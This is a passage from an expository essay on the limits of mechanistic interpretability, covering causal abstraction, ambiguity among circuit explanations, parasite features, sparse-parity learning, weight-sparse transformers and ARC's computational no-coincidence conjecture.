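Recovering a dictionary can be much easier when the data is random. In 2012, Spielman, Wang and Wright gave an efficient algorithm that recovers the true dictionary when it has as many features as there are dimensions, n, and each sample combines at most about √n of them at random. With 768 dimensions, the limit is about 28 features per sample. Arora, Ge and Moitra later proved similar results for larger dictionaries whose directions are not too similar. These guarantees don't cover a sparse autoencoder trained on a language model, where features such as "French"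 and "Paris" presumably occur together more often than they would by chance.

### Nodes without labels

Dictionary features come without names, and so would the nodes of any large graph learned from raw data. AI safety researchers have debated online whether a Bayesian network learned this way would be easier to understand than a neural network.

Skeptics argue that familiar examples are understandable mostly because of their labels. If we replace "smoking" and "cancer" with random strings, the lung cancer network makes the same predictions, but a reader learns almost nothing from it. With a billion unlabelled nodes, we would have to work out what each one corresponds to in the world, which is also the main problem in interpreting neural networks. Even a node labelled "tree" may not respond reliably to trees.

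Others reply that the structure still helps. We know how a Bayesian network gets from evidence to conclusions, because it uses a standard inference algorithm. If we discovered that a neural network was running such an algorithm on a large graph, we would count that as great progress, even if we couldn't yet interpret the nodes. A probabilistic model may also need fewer nodes for the same task, and some of its variables may keep labels from the data. These advantages are real, but having fewer nodes helps much more if ten remain than if a billion do. In either case, we need a way to check what a node represents.

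### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction offers such a check. We start with an algorithm that the network might be using and treat it as a small causal graph. An alignment gives each variable of the algorithm its own part of the network and a rule for translating that part's activations into the variable's values. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

$$\tau\big(\text{Run}(L_i)\big)=\text{Run}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

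for every permitted intervention i. Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, τ translates the network's state, and ω translates the intervention. In other words, intervening on the network and then translating the result has to give the same answer as making the corresponding change to the algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that this equation alone does not say where the network represents each variable, which is why the alignment must assign each one a separate part.

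For example, a network might receive two pairs of shapes and have to answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. Given (triangle, triangle) and (triangle, square), only the first pair matches, so the algorithm answers "false". Suppose we replace its result for the first pair with the one from a run on (square, triangle) and (triangle, triangle), where the first pair doesn't match. Both results are now "no match", so the algorithm answers "true". If the network uses the same algorithm, replacing the corresponding activations in the same way should make it answer "true" as well. The share of such swaps for which the network and the algorithm agree is called interchange intervention accuracy.

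As Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) report in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, an earlier study could not match this algorithm to any sets of neurons in a trained network, but rotating the activations in a layer revealed it. Distributed alignment search finds such rotations by gradient descent, adjusting the axes until the swaps produce the algorithm's answers.

### Explanations that pass the same tests

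Enough interventions can separate Markov-equivalent Bayesian networks, but explanations of a neural network can remain tied even after interventions.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. The network was small enough that they could list every circuit and run each one with the rest of the network deleted. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on every test input. For each of these circuits, they then looked for ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found 45,543 interpretations in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

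They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that could implement them. They found 159 alignments with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including some for each algorithm, so the swaps could not determine which algorithm the network used, or where.

As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had just one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had just one alignment. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

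These counts somewhat overstate the ambiguity. Méloux and colleagues did not require circuits to be minimal, so adding an idle connection to a valid circuit gives another valid circuit. But they report that preferring simpler or sparser explanations still did not leave just one.

Some of this ambiguity comes from the question rather than from a lack of evidence. In the earlier network where neurons a and b can each produce the output alone, {a} and {b} are both faithful circuits. No experiment can show which is the real one, because both work; experiments can only show that either neuron is enough. Knowing this matters for disabling the behaviour, because b would keep it going if only a were removed. For other purposes, such as predicting the output on ordinary inputs, Méloux and colleagues suggest that it may not matter if several explanations work equally well.

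### When any algorithm fits

Rotations are a fairly restrictive way to define new variables. If we allow any reversible transformation of each layer's activations, causal abstraction becomes trivial. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that solves the task, under four further assumptions:

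- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough room in its layers to match the algorithm's variables in order.

Under the second assumption, any layer's activations determine the whole input. A sufficiently complicated transformation can therefore compute what the algorithm would output after a swap. Under the third assumption, it can then produce activations that make the network give that output. Because the transformation itself computes the algorithm's output, a perfect score is not evidence about how the network normally computes its answer.

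This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested a simple algorithm for choosing the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. Using a neural network as the transformation, they matched the algorithm perfectly to language models with random weights. They also matched it to small trained models that couldn't do the task. Linear transformations came close to a perfect match only after the model was fully trained.

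Limiting the graph's complexity is therefore not enough for the first premise. We can make the graph as small as we like by hiding the computation in the definitions of its variables, so we also have to limit how complicated those definitions can be. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to set this limit without already knowing how networks encode information.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but draw a different conclusion. They compare it to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, physical systems implement computations trivially. They argue that a network implements any algorithm we can match to it in this way, because the match gives us real control over the network's output. But they think a good explanation should also predict what the network will do on new inputs or after further training. They cite evidence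 that variables found with linear transformations can do this, such as when a question about prices switches to another currency.

Sutter and colleagues' experiments on names support this reply. Their learned transformation had low accuracy on names it had not seen in training. Testing on new inputs can therefore expose some meaningless matches, though it can't prove that a match is genuine.

Restricting ourselves to linear transformations doesn't solve the problem completely. Suppose a layer has one neuron g that is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one, and that no later neuron reads. Another neuron, s, makes the next verb plural if it is positive and singular if it is negative. For "the man" and "the woman", s is −1. We now define two new variables,

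$$u=g,\qquad v=s-2g.$$

If we take u from "the woman" and v from "the man", then g is 1 and s is 1 + 2 = 3, so the verb becomes plural. The opposite swap gives s = −5, so the verb is singular. The original network never uses g, but these experiments seem to show that gender controls whether the verb is plural.

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in a real language model, Pythia-1B, using a rotation followed by a linear transformation of just two coordinates. They prove that such false features exist whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another steers the output. Under stricter conditions, a rotation alone is enough.

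Their second example is harder to recognise as false. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a 1 to the tens column, and a language model might plausibly do the same. The researchers found a variable in Llama-3.1-8B that seemed to store this 1, since swapping it could change the answer from 91 to 81. But removing the two coordinates they had used only lowered the model's accuracy at addition from 99.1% to 98.8%. Other components might have compensated. However, the direction that separated the inputs was also perpendicular to the one that changed the answer, whereas the two directions could line up for a genuine feature, which tracks whether the subject is singular or plural.

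## Do trained networks resemble the hard cases?

The argument that automated interpretability inherits the hardness of structure learning has one premise left, that trained networks are not an easy special case. The conclusion could mean any of three things:

- No efficient method finds small circuits in every network.
- No efficient method finds them in most of the networks that training produces.
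- No method will find them in the particular model we want to explain.

Adolfi and colleagues proved versions of the claim about every network, assuming P ≠ NP. Their proofs use networks that encode a clique problem, and nobody would train such a network. They also rule out efficient algorithms that fail on only a small number of networks, but trained networks are such a small share of all possible networks that they could still all be easy cases. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, point to cryptographic results showing that someone can build a network to hide its structure from a reader of its weights, but such a network is no more typical of trained networks than one that encodes a clique problem.

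To show that typical trained networks are hard, we would need a theorem about what training produces, or at least a well-tested conjecture. Sparse parity with noise has such a conjecture, because it seems to be hard on random samples, but the circuit theorems give us nothing similar for trained networks.

Hardness theorems describe how the required computation grows across an infinite family of networks, so they can't show that finding the smallest circuit is hard for a particular model. For any single network, some short program prints that circuit, and the only difficulty is that we don't know which program it is. For one model, we can only ask whether existing methods work on it in a reasonable amount of time.

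### How training learns parities

Trained networks may be easier than the worst case because gradient descent adjusts weights using averages over samples. If a structure leaves almost no trace in those averages, gradient descent gets little signal for learning it, so trained networks may seldom contain it. Sparse parities are a good test of this idea.

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained many kinds of small network on noiseless parities of two, three or four bits out of 10, 20 or 30. With large enough batches, every kind of network learned every size of problem within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the trials at some learning rate. The number of steps grew roughly as n to a multiple of k, where n is the total number of bits and k is the number of relevant bits, and the growth became steeper for larger n. These problems are small, since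 even the largest has only 27,405 possible sets of relevant bits.

The error usually stays close to 50% for most of training and then suddenly drops. Barak and colleagues show that the networks make steady progress that doesn't show up in the error. If the networks were guessing at random until they found the answer, some would have succeeded near the start, but none did in a million trials.

A single ReLU neuron illustrates how. Suppose it starts with equal positive weights on 31 bits, and the label y is the product of four of them. Gradient descent changes the weight of bit i in proportion to

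$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,x_i\cdot\mathbf{1}(\text{neuron active})\,\big],$$

where the last factor is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 otherwise. If bit i is relevant, multiplying y by $x_i$ cancels that bit and leaves a product of three bits. If it is irrelevant, the result is a product of five. The neuron is active when most of the bits are +1, and this correlates slightly with products of three bits and even less with products of five. The average works out at about 0.0025 in size for a relevant bit and 0.0003 for an irrelevant one.

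The relevant weights therefore change about nine times as fast. But on any one sample the quantity inside the average is 0, 1 or −1, so it takes hundreds of thousands of samples for the difference to stand out. With ten relevant bits out of 1,001, the average for a relevant bit shrinks to about 10⁻¹². We would then need about 3 × 10²³ samples just to make the noise as small as the signal, about as many samples as there are sets for a brute-force search to try.

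Barak and colleagues cite lower bounds showing that, with a constant level of noise, gradient descent on any architecture needs at least $n^{\Omega(k)}$ steps. Researchers who use parities to study delayed learning choose small ones. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) uses two bits out of 400, three out of 100 and four out of 50, and *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) uses three out of 40. Long training does learn these parities, but the largest problem has only about 230,000 candidate sets, few enough for a laptop to search by brute force.

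Larger parities become learnable if the training data contains the intermediate steps. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) studies a simplified transformer that sees a parity worked out one multiplication at a time. Each step combines only two earlier values, and the paper proves that the transformer can learn all the steps in a single gradient update. For a parity of ten bits out of 1,000, each step then means choosing among about half a million pairs instead of 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten. Human writing contains many worked solutions, so a language model could learn computations it would never find from questions and answers alone. But an interpretability researcher could look for the same intermediate values inside the model.

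The evidence from parities also concerns which functions a network learns, while the circuit theorems concern how its weights compute them. The version of the clique network that ignores its input computes a constant, which any network can learn, yet its small circuits are still hard to find. Even if trained networks only learned easy functions, they might implement them in ways that make their circuits hard to find.

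### Training for small circuits

Researchers can try to make training produce easy cases. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models at OpenAI on Python code, setting all but the largest weights to zero at every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron then has only a few input and output connections, which makes it harder for the model to spread one concept over many neurons.

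They wrote 20 simple tasks and used mask learning to find a small circuit for each. The nodes are single neurons or channels instead of whole attention heads, so the circuits describe the computation in much finer detail than most circuits found in GPT-2. When a sparse model and an ordinary dense model predicted code equally well, the sparse model's circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of the dense model's.

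The circuit for closing a string with the right quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and a second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the detector to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The main components have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, so someone might have been able to trace this circuit from the weights alone.

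Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It estimates the depth of nesting by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list should dilute this average and cause mistakes. Long lists did cause mistakes, both in this model and in dense models of similar ability. This supports the explanation better than a good score on the original prompts would, because the researchers used the circuit to predict the failure before seeing it.

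Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues have not been able to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think such models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. They also hand-picked circuits that looked simple to study, and each still took about a day of work.

To explain an existing dense model, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside it, with maps that translate activations between the two. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to choose a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect.

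Later work suggests that the benefits of sparsity extend to individual weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models.

But sparse networks can still be hard cases. In the clique network for a graph with 1,000 nodes, each edge neuron takes input from only two of the 1,000 node neurons, so one in 500 possible weights between those layers is nonzero. If sparse models are easier to analyse, that must be partly because training doesn't arrange their nonzero weights like a difficult clique problem. The results on 20 simple tasks are encouraging, but we can't infer from them what circuits for more complex behaviour would look like.

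### Redundant components

Dense models often contain several components that can do the same job. Earlier examples include the backup heads in GPT-2 small and Somani's quotation-mark model, which usually worked without the two heads that had seemed most important. Even in a sparse model, Gao and colleagues had to remove some redundant parts of the bracket circuit by hand.

Redundancy can make a sufficient circuit easier to find. Suppose a behaviour has five steps, and each step has its own three components, any one of which can perform it. There are then 3⁵ = 243 smallest circuits. Greedy deletion finds one of them in any order, because it removes spare components until one remains for each step.

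But finding out what would disable the behaviour is much harder. Removing any one or two components has no effect, so we have to remove all three components for the same step. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 487,344 groups of three, so testing every group is feasible. It would not be feasible with ten interchangeable heads, because there are about 8 × 10¹⁴ groups of ten.

Hadad and colleagues built their examples of cancelling pairs by hand, so the examples show what a network could contain rather than what training usually produces. There is much stronger evidence that real models contain backup components.

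### Whether large models have short explanations

Some critics doubt that large models have short explanations. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott compare neural networks to the weather and the brain, which scientists don't try to understand one molecule or one neuron at a time. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while a person can work with an explanation of perhaps a paragraph. They argue that if a paragraph could explain the model, engineers could probably have built a far simpler one instead.

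Their best point is that a model needs much of its complexity for exceptions that no simple rule covers, and a short explanation will tend to leave these out. Safety problems often arise in these exceptions, so an explanation that is right about ordinary inputs may fail when we need it most. For example, a circuit may omit the neurons for a rare password.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the months that Google DeepMind researchers spent on one circuit in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The circuit explained the model's behaviour less well after a slight change in the task's format. Hendrycks and Hiscott add that models often behave much the same after losing entire layers, and they see this as a reason to study patterns across many neurons instead of individual components. Researchers can use such patterns to detect or suppress a behaviour without fully explaining how it works.

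The argument from size counts strongly against a short explanation of everything a model does. A kilobyte can distinguish at most 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possibilities, while a terabyte of weights can take about 2 to the power of 8 trillion values. But an explanation of one behaviour doesn't have to determine all the weights. The quotation-mark circuit explains one behaviour with nine edges, without describing the rest of the model. Nobody yet knows how many important behaviours are this simple, and Gao and colleagues themselves say that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

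An older essay, *The limited upside of interpretability*, makes a related argument from computational irreducibility, the idea that for some systems no shortcut predicts the behaviour faster than running the system. One commenter replied that we may still be able to predict the facts that matter. We can't predict each move of the chess program AlphaZero without running it, but someone who understood roughly how it works could predict that it would win.

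If the critics are right, the difficulty is different from the one in the hardness theorems. The clique network contains a small circuit that is hard to find, but a network that doesn't compress has no small circuit, so even unlimited computing power would not help.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

An explanation might also be useful even if it is too long for a person to read. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, wants explanations that a computer can use, for example to estimate how often a model will fail badly. One comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* describes the hope that a network with a trillion parameters would have an explanation of roughly the same size.

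The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects such explanations to exist because of a proposal by the mathematician Timothy Gowers that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics happens for a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for instance, we would expect someone to find out why. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a conjecture about reversible logic circuits, which never send two different inputs to the same output.

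Take a circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. It has the rare property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs of this kind, and in a circuit that behaved like a random function, each would have a chance of $2^{-n}$ of giving such an output. The probability that none of them does is about

$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}}\approx e^{-2^n}.$$

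For n = 10, we would expect about 1,024 such inputs, and the chance of having none is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits do have the property, but for a clear reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

The conjecture states that some efficient program V can check explanations of this property. V receives a circuit and a proposed explanation, and it has to meet two conditions:

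- For every circuit with property P, there is an explanation of reasonable length (polynomial in the size of the circuit) that V accepts.
- For 99% of random circuits, V accepts no explanation at all.

The 99% matters because if the conjecture required V to reject every circuit without property P, it would imply that NP equals coNP, which ARC doesn't believe. Given a formula φ, we can build a circuit that leaves its last n bits alone if its first n bits satisfy φ and flips them otherwise. This circuit has property P exactly when φ is unsatisfiable, so such a V could check short proofs that formulas are unsatisfiable. The conjecture avoids this by allowing V to wrongly accept a small share of circuits.

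If the conjecture is true, even a strange-looking circuit with property P has an explanation that we could check quickly. We might still be unable to find it, just as we can check a clique much faster than we can find one. Dunbar and Aaronson write that if the conjecture is false, that would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common, and we should expect some inside AI models. They propose a version for neural networks with random weights, where the rare property is that no input in a given set makes every output negative. They show that such networks behave almost like random functions if they are wide enough and their activation function averages zero. ReLU has to be shifted to meet the second condition.

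As of November 2026, ARC had not announced a proof or disproof of the conjecture. Eric Neyman, a researcher there, reports that in ARC's experiments, the small circuits with the property had very obvious structure. Glauber De Bona, in *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture*, is inclined to think the conjecture is false. He shows that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies a version of itself with a failure rate as close to zero as we like, although checking becomes much slower as the rate falls. He also notes that a disproof would imply P ≠ NP, so one should be very difficult to find. ARC thinks the conjecture is probably impossible to prove from the standard axioms of mathematics, even if it is true.

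### Random and trained networks

ARC has made more progress on networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) starts from the distribution of the inputs and approximates the statistics of the activations one layer at a time. For wide networks, this estimates the average output with less computation than running the network on many random inputs. The guarantee holds on average over random weights, but training makes weights far from random.

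Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledges that the group doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial network with this kind of added structure. ARC plans to record structure as training creates it, partly because it could be hidden in the finished weights.

Even very small trained networks remain hard to explain. *AlgZoo*, a collection that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released in January 2026, includes networks that read a list of numbers and give the position of the second-largest. ARC counts a network as explained if we can estimate its accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. The estimate should also be at least as precise as one obtained by testing random inputs with the same amount of computation.

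| Length of list | Neurons | Parameters | Accuracy | Explained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | About 99.99% | Yes |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | No |

For lists of two numbers, the researchers divided the possible inputs into six regions where the network is linear and checked each one. This gave an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the computation, so this method would not work for lists of ten.

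In the network with 432 parameters, ARC researchers identified what five of the neurons do. One approximately tracks the largest number before the latest one, and others compare the latest number with similar maxima. Most of the other 11 neurons have denser connections, and nobody at ARC has turned the partial account into a good estimate of the network's accuracy. ARC would consider such an estimate a major breakthrough.

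ARC's standard is much stricter than circuit faithfulness, so this failure doesn't mean circuit discovery would fail on the same network. With only 16 neurons, a computer could test all 65,536 possible circuits in moments. The hard part is working out how the neurons produce the answer together, which theorems about choosing a small subset of neurons don't cover.
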